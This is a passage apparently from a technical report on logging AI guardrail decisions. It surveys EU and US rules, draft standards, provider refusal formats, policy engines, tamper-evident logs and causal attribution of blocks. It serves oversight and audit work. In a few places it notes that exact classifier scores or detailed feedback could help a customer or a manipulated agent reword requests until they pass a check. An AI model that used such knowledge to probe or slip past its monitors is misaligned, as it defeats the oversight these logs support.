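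The starting date is also open to dispute. The Omnibus postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to have applied since August 2, 2026. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave that date before the amendment. However, the postponed sections include the provisions that classify systems as high-risk. A deployer could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk before December 2027, so the right cannot apply until then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Annex III list, which already exists. The applicant's reading fits the text of the postponement better, though it would give people a right to explanations more than a year before anyone has to keep the logs.

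Article 86's right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide one. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, published a contribution arguing that the article's practical effect may be limited because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains an equivalent right. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), after a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit score. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. It added that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. Such an explanation would come close to recourse validity, because the customer would learn which changes could reverse the decision.

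### The logging standards

Two technical standards are meant to explain how to build a log, which Article 12 does not do. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for AI logging, and prEN 18229-1 is its European companion. Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard provides the technical specification, and the European one relates it to the Act.

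Smith reported on June 5, 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final-draft stage. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, lists the standard as "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but still shows the German version as a project. StandICT.eu's undated listing, also titled *Artificial intelligence*, shows it as a final draft. ISO may have published the standard since June, but neither listing confirms this. prEN 18229-1 is at an earlier stage, open for comments from national bodies. The European versions are planned for publication in May and June 2027, about half a year before the first logging duties apply.

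iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* reproduces the November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, whose wording may have changed since. It groups the triggers for logging by where they arise:

| Source of the trigger | Examples in the draft |
|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, unusual inputs, potential attacks, user requests and their outcomes |
| Automated monitoring | Adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain, model drift |
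| Human oversight | Interventions by the people supervising the system |

A "trigger" here is whatever causes the system to write a log entry, not the event in which a constraint takes effect. No category is specifically about guardrails or refusals. The bank's rejection would fit under the outcome of a user request, and a blocked attempt to steal data would fit under potential attacks. Elsewhere, the draft gives entries "triggered by threshold violations or policy rules" as an example of conditional logging. A system could follow that example by writing an entry whenever rule 7 applied, without naming the rule in the entry.

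According to the draft, an entry can include a timestamp, the component or person it came from, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. In ISO's language, "can" expresses a possibility, while "shall" expresses a requirement. The bank's entry might give 10:42 as the time, "eligibility filter" as the source, which would identify the deciding layer, and "inference" as the event code. The event code distinguishes an inference from an error or a user's override, but it does not distinguish one ground of rejection from another, so it would not be a reason code. The rule and the age of the bankruptcy could go into the data field, but the list does not require them. An annex contains a fuller information model, an example of how to structure the data, but the annex is informative and therefore not binding.

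Clause 8 of the draft standard sets out what to log. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the draft published by VDE, the German electrical engineering association, logs must capture error codes, messages, severity, impact and system context, among other things. They must also show how the system handled an error, including retries, fallback mechanisms, notices to the user and escalation.

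The draft's error-handling fields seem to require a record of fallbacks and their causes, but a company could reasonably conclude that they don't apply to a guardrail that worked as intended. The draft defines an error as a discrepancy between a result and the correct or specified one, and there is no such discrepancy when a classifier correctly flags a dangerous question and the system sends it to a weaker model. If the company treated each intervention as an error to make the fields apply, its error statistics would count successful blocks as failures.

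The draft has stricter requirements for the design of the log than for individual decisions. The technical documentation must, where applicable, explain and justify the criteria for choosing which events to log. Companies must base that choice on risk, so a company that relied on a guardrail to control a serious risk would find it hard to justify leaving the guardrail's interventions out of the log. Logs must also let people connect several events where this is necessary to manage risk and technically feasible. That could help an auditor connect the blocked email in *Auditable Agents* with the altered version that followed.

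prEN 18229-1 has a definition that suits blocked actions well. In the May 2026 draft, which iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* reproduces, an event is a change of state or circumstances, and a note adds that an expected change that does not occur also counts. An email that an agent tried to send and that never left is an event in this sense. The draft groups the events to log mainly by the purposes in Article 12, with separate provisions for hazardous situations, substantial modifications, monitoring after sale and monitoring by the deployer.

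The draft also explains that the logs must let a provider or authority reconstruct enough of the system's functioning to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The log of the bank's system could meet this test by showing that the approved version was running and processing loan applications, without showing whether rule 7 was the right ground for rejecting application 4711. If a possible harm is irreversible, the draft goes beyond the Act's six-month minimum and requires the provider to plan for logs to last until people can identify and attribute the harm.

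### Decisions about large models

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) requires developers who sign it to record more about a threshold than the logging standards require about a blocked request. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter covers models with systemic risk, the most capable general-purpose models. The underlying legal duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and these developers have been subject to fines since August 2, 2026. Developers with models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

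A signatory defines levels of risk, usually based on a model's capabilities, and sets out in advance how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. When it releases a model, it gives the EU's AI Office a report with a detailed justification for accepting the risk, including the safety margin. The report must also state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold and describe how the company decided to go ahead. It therefore records the decision to release the model, the rule used to judge the risk and the reason for accepting it.

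These requirements mainly concern decisions to proceed. A company that abandons a model before release does not have to submit the report due when a model enters the market. It must still document the key decisions in its risk assessment, and the AI Office can request that documentation, but the public may never learn why the company abandoned the model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires less explanation of the reasons for a decision. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they review their assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of the risk assessments and their results. The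 law does not expressly require them to explain how those results led to the decision.

When a company materially changes its framework, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. This partly answers Mowshowitz's complaint that developers can move their own thresholds, since California still lets them do so but requires them to explain why. Companies must also justify redactions as far as confidentiality allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

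As amended, New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach. It applies from January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, compared with California's usual 15 days. These reports cover incidents, such as dangerous loss of control over a model, rather than the routine use of thresholds. A company that quietly shelved a model after tests showed it had crossed a threshold might have no incident to report.

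### Credit denials

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for rejecting applications. Under 12 CFR 1002.9, part of the federal rules against lending discrimination, a creditor that rejects an application must generally notify the applicant within 30 days. The notice must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to meet the creditor's internal standards, or did not reach a qualifying score, is insufficient. "Lending policy, rule 7" would therefore be a good entry in an internal log, but it would be unlawful as the explanation to the applicant because it identifies the rule without giving the reason.

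The official interpretation requires a creditor's stated reasons to describe accurately the factors it considered or scored, but the creditor does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, "length of residence" is enough, even though it doesn't tell the applicant how many years were needed.

When there are several reasons, the creditor must disclose the principal ones. The regulation sets no number, but the interpretation advises that more than four are unlikely to help. For scoring systems it permits various methods of selection and describes two. Suppose an applicant loses points on three factors:

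| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among applicants who just passed | Average among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 35 | 40 | 42 |
| Credit history | 12 | 30 | 20 |
| Length of employment | 18 | 20 | 30 |

One method compares the applicant with those who just passed, and the largest shortfall is then in credit history, at 18 points. The other compares the applicant with everyone who applied, and the largest shortfall is then in length of employment, at 12 points. A lender that gave one principal reason could lawfully give either for the same decision and scores. If the record omits the method, a later reader can't tell why the lender chose the reason it gave.

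The interpretation also covers decisions made in stages. If an application fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If it passes and a loan officer then rejects it, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment, even if the score included the same factors. If the score is inconclusive and the officer then rejects the application, the reasons must come from both. A creditor therefore has to know which stage determined the outcome before it can write a lawful notice.

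If a factor such as a bankruptcy leads to automatic denial, the creditor must disclose that specific factor. Such a factor is the closest legal counterpart to a guardrail with a fixed rule. However, a lender that stops at the bankruptcy check can honestly give the bankruptcy as its only reason, even if the applicant's score would also have led to denial. Lenders must generally keep the application and the notice for 25 months, or 12 months for business credit.

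### Online content

The EU's Digital Services Act has required hosting services in general to provide statements of reasons since February 17, 2024. Article 17 applies when a service restricts a user's content or account because the content is illegal or breaches the service's terms. These restrictions include removing a post, making it less visible, cutting off payments and suspending the account.

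Here the text expressly requires all three elements. The service must describe the restriction, the facts it relied on, and any use of automated means in the decision. It must identify the legal or contractual ground and explain why the content falls under it. The statement must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible and allow the user to effectively use the available remedies. "You breached our community rules" would normally be insufficient because it doesn't identify the rule or explain how it applies to the post.

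Article 17 has no special procedure for cases where several grounds could apply. It requires the service to state the ground it "relied on", so a service that removes a post for nudity need not investigate whether the post also infringes copyright. If the user successfully appeals the nudity finding, the service may remove the post again for copyright infringement. The duty to support effective remedies is an argument for disclosing both grounds when the service already knows of both, but the article does not expressly require this.

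Online platforms, except small ones, must also send their statements to a public database run by the European Commission. This makes it possible to study how platforms fill them in. Article 17 itself sets no retention period.

### Handovers in automated driving

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can keep to their lane and control their speed without the driver's continuous attention. These cars must carry a recorder that logs certain events, such as when the system switches on, begins an emergency maneuver or signals the driver to take over. For each event, the recorder stores its type, the date, the time and, where the regulation lists one, the reason.

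The reasons are recorded as codes from a fixed list. The codes for a request that the driver take over include a planned event, an unplanned event, an unavailable driver, a driver who is absent or has unfastened the seat belt, and a system failure. Because every manufacturer has to use the same list, investigators can compare entries from different cars.

These codes give less detail than a credit notice. Roadworks, bad weather and missing lane markings could all count as unplanned events, so an investigator may know that the car reached a limit of what it could handle but not which one. When several events happen at almost the same time, the recorder may give them a single timestamp, but the entries must show their order. The regulation does not require the recorder to identify the most important event. If the driver unfastens the seat belt just before a sensor fails, the order is useful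 evidence, but it doesn't prove that unfastening the belt caused the handover.

Once the recorder is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. National law determines who can obtain the data.

### The requirements compared

The entries for the two logging standards describe drafts, which apply only if a law or contract requires them or a company chooses to follow them.

| Text | Who is bound | Event | Rule | Reason | Recipient | Retention |
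|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Yes | Not expressly | Not expressly | Providers, deployers and authorities | At least six months |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers of most Annex III systems | The system's role | Not expressly | Main elements | Affected person | None set |
| ISO/IEC 24970 (draft) | Organizations that adopt it | Yes | Optional | Details of errors; otherwise optional | Authorized log users | According to legal need |
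| prEN 18229-1 (draft) | Mainly providers that adopt it | Yes, including expected changes that fail to occur | Not expressly | Not expressly | Providers, deployers and authorities | Longer where harm is irreversible |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Release of a model | Risk levels and criteria | Justification for going ahead | AI Office | Documentation kept up to date |
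| California SB 53; New York's RAISE Act is similar | Large frontier developers | Release of a model; safety incidents | Published thresholds | For changes to the framework and redactions | Public and state authorities | California: unredacted information for five years |
| 12 CFR 1002.9 | US creditors | Denial or other adverse action | Insufficient alone | Specific principal reasons | Applicant | 25 months; generally 12 for business credit |
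| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Hosting services in the EU | Restriction | Legal or contractual ground | Facts and explanation | User; public database for most platforms | None set |
| UN Regulation 157 | Manufacturers of cars with automated lane keeping | Yes, with the time | No | Code from a fixed list | Those entitled under national law | Until newer entries overwrite it |

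## What runtime guardrails write to the log

Laws and standards let engineers decide most of what a log contains, so the log keeps the reason for a block only if someone designed a field for it. The example of the email with the confidential price list shows where such fields are needed and where information is lost.

### From interception to log entry

The policy engine receives the proposed email before the mail server does. It first normalizes the request by translating it into a standard form. One agent may call its mail tool `send_mail` and another `email.send`, and rule 12, which forbids sending confidential files to outside addresses, has to work for both. Aravind lists a normalized description of actions as one of the central requirements for a system like AgentWall. If the standard form included the file's name but not its "confidential" label, the engine could not apply rule 12,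 and the log would not show why.

The engine then evaluates its rules. Rule 1 permits the email and rule 12 forbids it, so the engine denies it under deny-overrides. The engine withholds the email from the mail server, writes the decision record and returns a message to the agent.

If the engine crashed after stopping the email but before writing the record, the company would have no explanation for the block. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway through which agents reach an application's tools. When an agent asks to change data, the gateway writes an audit entry before it replies or executes anything. The log could then contain an entry for an action that never happened, so the gateway records the outcome of each execution under a separate identifier.

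### Refusals from Anthropic's models

When a classifier at the model's provider stops a request, the company using the model learns only what the provider returns. Anthropic sends a refusal as a normal response with the HTTP status code for success. The `stop_reason` field contains "refusal", and `stop_details` contains the category and explanation. Monitoring software that looks only for failed requests will therefore miss every refusal, and Anthropic advises developers to log refusals as separate events.

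There are now five categories: `cyber`, `bio`, `frontier_llm`, `reasoning_extraction` (requests that the model reproduce its internal reasoning) and `general_harms` (the rest of the usage policy). The caller learns the policy area but not the rule within it, the classifier's score or the threshold.

Anthropic charges for a refusal that comes before any output only in the `bio`, `frontier_llm` and `reasoning_extraction` categories, where it measures few false positives. An engineer reading old logs therefore has a small reason to trust a `bio` label more than a `cyber` one.

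A fallback is easier to miss in the log than a refusal because, once the second model has answered, `stop_reason` has the ordinary value for a finished answer and `stop_details` is empty. The only evidence is the model's name, the handoff marker, and a list of attempts called `usage.iterations`. A company that stored only the text and the stop reason would have no record that a classifier had fired.

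Later turns may lack even the handoff marker. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic may send the rest of the conversation straight to the second model to avoid a refusal it can predict. Those turns contain no marker because no model declined them. If a user complains about a weak answer on the fifth turn, the record of the first turn may explain why a weaker model answered, but the company can find that record only if its log connects the turns.

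The format has also changed within a few months, which probably explains the conflict between Anthropic's guide and UK AISI's documentation for Inspect. In June, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) showed a handoff marker that contained only the two models' names. The current marker adds a `trigger` field with the category of the refusal. Inspect's statement that the interface does not report the category fits the June version. A company that compares refusals over time should store the interface version, or it may mistake a new field for a new kind of refusal.

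### Several formats at OpenAI

OpenAI uses different formats for different layers. When the model itself declines, the reply contains a refusal object. According to OpenAI's *Class ResponseOutputRefusal*, a reference page for programmers, the object has a type and a free-text explanation. It has no category, so a program can count these refusals but can't reliably sort them by reason.

When OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards block a customer's access or request, the customer receives an error with the code `cyber_policy`. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes two situations that produce this error. If suspicious activity in a customer's traffic exceeds certain thresholds, which the page does not give, OpenAI may suspend access for one user or the whole organization. For customers with zero data retention, whose content OpenAI does not keep, it may also block a single request that looks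 suspicious. These customers can't tell from the code alone whether OpenAI has suspended access or blocked one request.

Suppose a user sends a series of suspicious requests on Monday, and OpenAI suspends the user's access. If the user asks for a harmless translation on Tuesday, the request fails with `cyber_policy`, although it has nothing to do with security. A log that paired this code with the text of the translation would make the classifier look far too sensitive. Monday's requests caused the block, so an accurate record would state that the block applied to the account and refer to the earlier events.

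When OpenAI notifies a user of an extra safety check, an automated check may only be delaying the answer. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, users should not take the notice to mean that the company has found a violation. A business that logged the notice as "policy violation" would attribute to OpenAI a judgment it had not made.

OpenAI has another format, the safety alert, for activity that the user may not have intended. *Retrieve a safety alert* lists four types: data transfer, data access, destructive activity and "other". The price-list email would fit the first. The alert includes the request and response IDs, so a company can match it to its own log. It also has a `reason` field, but OpenAI derives the text from the type, so "Potentially unintended data access" only restates the type.

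The `request_paused` field is the easiest in the alert to misread. A value of "true" means that OpenAI registered a block, but it does not confirm that the response stopped. The company still has to check whether the email was sent and record the result separately.

The log entry also depends on the product. The technology site Notebookcheck reports that when a check flags an action by GPT-6 Astra, users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex can review the action before the task continues, while in the API the task stops. The same trigger can therefore be logged as an approved action in one product and a stopped task in another.

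### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

In the formats they used in 2025, three other large providers returned more detail about the strength of a match. Google's Gemini interface gave a probability band, from negligible to high, for each category of harm. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service gave a severity level for each category and marked the categories that had caused it to filter the text. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails could return a trace listing the filters that had intervened, with a confidence level and the strength setting the customer had chosen. For one check, on whether an answer agreed with its source documents, the trace included a numerical score and the threshold.

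The difference probably reflects who sets the limit. Customers of these three services could adjust many of the filters themselves, and to do that they need to know how close a text came to the limit. OpenAI's cybersecurity checks and Anthropic's classifiers guard partly against the customer, who could use an exact score to find a wording that just passes.

| Response | Layer | Category | Rule | Score or threshold |
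|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refusal | A category indicates a classifier; an empty one leaves it open | Five, or none | No | No |
| OpenAI model refusal | The model | No, only free text | No | No |
| OpenAI `cyber_policy` error | Safeguards, but not always whether on the request or the account | Cybersecurity | No | No |
| OpenAI safety alert | A safety check outside the reply | Four types | No | No |
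| Google Gemini (2025) | Filter on the prompt or the answer | Yes | No | Probability band |
| Azure OpenAI (2025) | Filter on the prompt or the answer | Yes | Only the customer's own blocklists | Severity level |
| Bedrock Guardrails (2025) | Type of filter | Yes | The customer's own topics and filters | Confidence level; numerical for some checks |

### Open Policy Agent and Cedar

A company that runs its own policy engine wrote the rules and can record them in full. Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source engine, can log every decision it makes. Each entry includes an identifier, the time, the policy queried, the input, the result and the revision of the policy files. An engineer can usually rerun the decision using the input and the revision.

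The entry records the result the policy returns, which does not automatically include the rules that fired. If the company's policy returns only "false" for the email, the log will contain "false". For rule 12 to appear in the log, whoever writes the policy has to include the rule's identifier in the result. Two companies can therefore use the same engine and log format and end up with very different records.

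Cedar's list of determining policies supplies the identifier without extra work. For the email, the list would contain rule 12. If the supplier were also a competitor, the list would also include rule 15, which forbids mail to competitors. In either case, it would omit the permission in rule 1. Cedar returns the list to the application, which must store it along with the policy version.

### One code or all the results

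Zhu and colleagues take a different approach to a request that fails several checks. OpenPort's gateway runs its checks in a fixed order: the agent's credentials, network restrictions, rate limits, granted permissions, policy constraints and the boundary between customers' data. If the checks are p₁ to pₙ, the gateway takes the reason code from the first one that fails:

i* = min { i : pᵢ(request) = false }

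Suppose the agent tries to attach a confidential file to an external email, but it has no requests left for this minute and lacks permission to send external mail. The gateway records `agent.rate_limited`. The agent waits, tries again and gets `agent.scope_denied`. An administrator grants the permission, and the third attempt fails with `agent.policy_denied`. All three codes are correct, but the first two records don't show that another check would also block the request.

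In OpenPort, the same request under the same conditions always gets the same code, so programs can react to it safely. OpenPort recommends a response to each code. The agent should slow down after `agent.rate_limited` and bring the matter to a human operator after `agent.policy_denied`.

OpenPort's minimum audit fields identify the application, the key, the user on whose behalf the agent acted, and the person who approved the action. They also include identifiers that connect a request to its execution, but not the rule applied or the policy version. The protocol recommends saving a snapshot of the policy when the gateway creates a draft, which is a proposed action awaiting approval. But a request that fails authorization must not create a draft, so the snapshot is missing for requests that policy denied outright.

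A "denied" status can mean that the gateway refused only immediate execution. In the paper's sample entry, an agent asks to delete a transaction permanently and immediately. The entry has the status "denied" and the code `agent.auto_execute_disabled`, but the gateway has created a draft that a human can still approve. Counting "denied" entries as prevented deletions would therefore give too high a number.

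AgentWall's log has a field for the mechanism that made the decision, which can be the policy or a rate limit. Aravind tested it by sending 35 commands in under a minute against a limit of 30. The log showed 30 allowed commands and 5 denials attributed to the rate limit. Without that field, an engineer might have searched the policy for a rule against the 31st command, even though it was no different from the 30th.

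The field for the deciding mechanism is less helpful in the failed test with the temporary folder, where a broad deny rule applied before the rule that should have asked the user. Aravind lists the log fields as the time, the agent software, the decision, the deciding mechanism and the command. Both rules belong to the policy, so the entry would contain "deny" and "policy" but not which rule applied. Aravind could recognize the mistake because he had written down the expected answer beforehand, but an ordinary user has no such answer to compare with the log.

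### The server's reason and the agent's reason

An agent's own explanation is an unreliable reason to log, because a language model's explanation may not match what produced its choice, and an attacker who has manipulated the agent may have influenced the explanation too. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, which shares two authors with OpenPort, requires the agent to make specific claims, such as the recipient of a message or the number of records it will export. A server compares each claim with facts it holds independently.

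The server runs 18 checks, each of which returns a match, a minor problem, a contradiction or "unknown". The strictest result determines the verdict. A contradiction leads to a denial, while a minor problem or an unknown leads to a review. The server then combines this verdict with the ordinary permission checks and again uses the strictest result, so a persuasive explanation cannot get the agent anything the permissions forbid.

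The record contains the outcome of all 18 checks, whereas OpenPort keeps one code. If the email failed on both its destination and its attachment, a reader could see both problems. The record also contains the values the server compared, but not the agent's free-text summary. The paper recommends giving the agent less detail than the auditor, because precise feedback would help a manipulated agent adjust its claims until they passed.

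The paper tests four versions of the system on 96 cases with a serious contradiction. When any written justification was enough, the system allowed 60 of them. Checking the explanation's format reduced this to 55, and comparing the explanation with the proposed action reduced it to 35. The full set of checks allowed none. Its authors wrote both the cases and the expected answers, so the result shows that the software follows its specification but gives little evidence of how the checks would fare against real attackers.

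Another of their results is a good reason to record versions. They stored claims from four language models and later ran a newer version of the checker on them. Of 203 responses, 56 got a different verdict, although the claims had not changed. Of these, 47 went from review to denial, and the other 9 had originally been allowed. They could not reconstruct the old checker's exact code because the early files did not identify it.

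### A complete record for the email

The following record combines these designs. The company runs its own classifier here, so it has the score. All values are invented.

```json
{
  "decision_id": "dec-20418",
  "time": "2026-10-05T10:42:07Z",
  "request": {
    "action": "send_email",
    "recipient_type": "external_supplier",
    "file_label": "confidential",
    "file_digest": "sha256:71be...",
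    "instruction_sources": ["user", "supplier_email"]
  },
  "agent_claim": {
    "purpose": "answer_supplier_query",
    "server_check": "match"
  },
  "checks": [
    {"layer": "model", "result": "proposed_action"},
    {"layer": "classifier", "version": "3.2",
     "score": 0.41, "threshold": 0.80, "result": "pass"},
    {"layer": "policy_engine", "policy_version": "2026-09-30",
     "rules_fired": [1, 12],
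     "combination_rule": "deny_overrides", "result": "deny"},
    {"layer": "mail_account", "result": "not_reached"}
  ],
  "decision": "deny",
  "deciding_layer": "policy_engine",
  "deciding_rules": [12],
  "reason_code": "external_confidential",
  "fallback": "none",
  "effect": "email_not_sent",
  "message_returned": "Confidential files cannot go to outside addresses.",
  "previous_entry_hash": "sha256:9f3c..."
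}
```

The record can't show that the mail account would also have blocked the email, but a reader can at least see from "not_reached" that they shouldn't assume this check passed. Similarly, "none" in the fallback field means that no other model took over. If one had, the field would list both models and the trigger. If the field were absent, a reader couldn't tell whether there was no fallback or nobody had logged it.

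Each field answers a question that the others cannot:

| If this is missing | Nobody can later establish |
|---|---|
| Recipient type and file label | Whether the email met rule 12's condition |
| Instruction sources | Whether the supplier's message could have planted the request |
| Agent's claim and the server's check | Whether the agent misdescribed what it was doing |
| Classifier version, score and threshold | How close the classifier came to firing, and whether a later version would differ |
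| Policy version | What rule 12 prohibited on that day |
| All rules that fired | Which permission rule 12 overrode, and whether other prohibitions fired |
| Combination rule | Why rule 12 prevailed over rule 1 |
| "Not reached" for the mail account | Whether that check passed or never ran |
| Deciding layer | Whether to correct the classifier, the policy or the account if the block was a mistake |
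| Deciding rule | Which rule an engineer should examine |
| Reason code | How many emails the company stopped on the same ground |
| Fallback | Whether another model handled the request |
| Effect | Whether the email stayed unsent |
| Message returned | What the user could have known about the reason |
| Hash of the previous entry | Whether someone has altered the earlier log |

Some of these answers can be found in other records. A company that archives every version of its policy can use the logged time to work out which version was in force, if its clocks are right and it knows when each version took effect. AgentWall applies a changed policy immediately, even mid-session, so an archive that gives only the date of each change would not be enough.

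### Tampering and privacy

A company that wrongly blocked a customer, or let a dangerous action through, has a motive to edit its log. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, an append-only log prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. At the third, each entry in a hash-chained log also contains a hash, a short code computed from the entry before it. If someone changed "deny" to "allow" in the email's record, its hash would no longer match the one in the next entry. At the highest level, the system signs its entries digitally so that outsiders can verify them.

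A hash chain alone doesn't expose tampering by an administrator who can rewrite the whole log, because that person can recompute every hash. Signatures help if someone else holds the signing key. Neither method reveals events the system never logged or shows that a logged entry was true.

Checking and recording an agent's actions adds little delay. Aegis, a program described by Nian and colleagues, checks actions before they run and keeps signed, hash-chained records. Across 1,000 actions, the whole process, including the policy check, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

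Privacy is a harder constraint. If the log stored the blocked email in full, it would contain the confidential price list that rule 12 was meant to protect, possibly where more people could read it. Zhu and colleagues therefore forbid passwords and access tokens in audit entries, advise against storing full requests, and prohibit the agent from using its credentials to read the log. Open Policy Agent can remove chosen fields from the input before logging it and record which fields it removed.

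The file digest in the sample record is also a hash. An auditor who has the price list can confirm that it is the file the agent tried to send, but nobody can read the prices from the digest. A digest gives much less protection to short or predictable content, such as a phone number, because an attacker can compute the digests of all the likely values and compare them with the one in the log.

A digest also can't be used to judge the decision once the original is gone. If the company deletes the price list and the customer later argues that it was never confidential, the record proves only that the file was labeled confidential. To settle such disputes, the company would have to keep the original somewhere with stricter access than the log for as long as it expects anyone to challenge the block.

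## What it means for one rule to have caused a block

The sample record lists rule 12 as the deciding rule, which is easy to defend when rule 12 is the only prohibition that fired. If the supplier is also a competitor, rule 15, which forbids mail to competitors, fires too, and either rule alone would have stopped the email. The list of fired rules is then not enough to determine which one caused the block, because the answer depends partly on what counts as a cause.

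### The but-for test

Under the simplest definition, a rule caused the block if the email would have gone through without that rule. Lawyers call this the but-for test. If the mail account may send external mail and rule 12 is the only prohibition that fired, removing rule 12 leaves rule 1, which permits the email, so rule 12 passes the test.

The test fails when two rules prohibit the same email. Removing either rule 12 or rule 15 doesn't change the outcome, because the other rule still denies the email. Neither rule passes, so an overdetermined denial has no cause under the test, although the rules obviously stopped the email.

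The negative result is still useful to an engineer. If the block was a mistake, correcting rule 12 alone will not release the email. But the test doesn't identify what to write in a field labeled "cause".

One can also ask the same question about the facts of the request, such as whether the email would have gone through if the file had not been confidential. An engineer can change the rules, but a user can usually change only the facts. The two versions can have different answers for the same denial.

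### Actual causation

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause" that handles such cases. Liu, Shao and Liao (2026), in *Beyond But-for Test*, apply its modified version to networks of arguments that attack and defend one another. The definition has three conditions:

1. The supposed cause and the outcome both occurred.
2. Changing the supposed cause would have changed the outcome, possibly while some other things are held as they actually were. The cause may have several parts, which can change together.
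3. No smaller part of the supposed cause meets the first two conditions.

The email to the competitor goes through if rules 12 and 15 are both removed, but not if only one is. The cause of the block is therefore the pair, and each rule is only part of it. Liu and colleagues get the same result for an argument that two other arguments each protect from attack. Neither of the two passes the but-for test alone, but together they count as the cause.

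The permission to hold things fixed matters when one check runs before another. Return to the original example, where rule 12 is the only prohibition that fired but the mail account lacks the right to send external mail. Rule 12 fails the but-for test here too, because without it the email would reach the mail server and the server would reject it. Yet the server never received the email. This is preemption, in which one cause takes effect before a backup can. Three statements describe the system:

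- The engine denies the email if rule 12 is in force.
- The server rejects the email if the account lacks the right and the engine did not deny it.
- The email is blocked if the engine denies it or the server rejects it.

The server did not actually reject anything. An analyst can hold that fact fixed and remove rule 12. The email then goes out, so rule 12 is the cause. This combination could not happen in practice, because without rule 12 the server would have rejected the email. The analyst uses it only to isolate how the block came about. The same test does not show that the missing right was a cause, because the engine denies the email whether or not the account has the right.

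It doesn't distinguish between rules 12 and 15 either, because both fired and holding rule 15 as it actually was means leaving it in force. A record therefore supports the claim that rule 12 alone caused the block if it marks the mail account as "not reached", but not if it shows that two rules fired.

Liu and colleagues prove that, in their setting, every but-for cause is also an actual cause, so the new definition adds causes without removing any. But the analyst still has to choose which version of the definition to use and how to model the system. Under Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions, the analyst can switch rule 15 off while examining rule 12, and each rule then counts as a cause by itself. If the analyst's model leaves out the order of the checks and includes only that the email is blocked if rule 12 is in force or the account lacks the right, the two obstacles look equal, and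 the pair becomes the cause.

### Degrees of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed in 2004 that causes can have different degrees of responsibility. To find the degree for a rule, count the fewest other changes that would be needed before the rule made the difference by itself. If that number is k, the degree of responsibility is:

1 / (k + 1)

If only rule 12 fired, removing it would lift the block, so k is 0 and its responsibility is 1. If rule 15 fired too, rule 12 becomes decisive only after rule 15 is removed, and vice versa, so k is 1 and each rule has a responsibility of 1/2. With three independently sufficient rules, each becomes decisive only after the other two are removed, so each has a responsibility of 1/3. A rule that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0.

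These numbers help identify redundant protection. If rule 12 has a responsibility of 1 in most of the denials where it fires, deleting it would let many emails through. If its responsibility rarely exceeds 1/2, other rules usually cover the same requests.

They are less suitable as shares of blame, because they depend on how the policy is written. Suppose an administrator replaces rule 15 with two identical rules, one for each of two departments, and both fire on this email. The policy blocks exactly the same messages as before, but rule 12's responsibility falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The degrees also don't have to add up to 1, as the scored guardrails below show. And when two rules are equally sufficient, their degrees are tied, so the measure can't be used to choose a single rule to record.

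### The policy as a function

To find out what a user could change, it helps to treat the whole policy as one function. A decision function takes a full description of a request and returns a verdict:

D: X → {ALLOW, DENY}

X is the set of all possible requests, each described by a fixed list of facts, such as the recipient, the file's label and whether the message is encrypted. The function includes the combination rule, which also determines what deleting a prohibition would achieve:

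| Combination rule | When the system allows a request | What happens if someone deletes one prohibition that fired |
|---|---|---|
| Any prohibition wins (Cedar) | A permission fires and no prohibition does | The request passes only if no other prohibition fires and some permission does |
| Any violation rejects (Gatekeeper, a tool for checking requests to run software) | No violation rule fires | The request passes only if no other violation rule fires |
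| First match wins (*MetaPermit*) | The first rule whose condition holds is an "allow" rule | If that prohibition was the first match, the next matching rule decides |

A set S of facts about request x guarantees its denial if the decision function D returns DENY for every possible request that shares those facts. S is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any fact from it would break this guarantee.

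This definition works even when no rule fired. Suppose a Cedar policy has no prohibitions and only two permissions, one for mail inside the company and one for public files. The email to the supplier matches neither, so the result is an implicit denial. The minimal sufficient reason is that the address is outside the company and the file is confidential. Both facts are needed for the denial, so changing either one reverses it. If the policy instead has one rule that bans outside addresses and another that bans confidential files, each fact is enough for a denial, and the user has to change both to send the email.

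### Which explanations can reverse a denial

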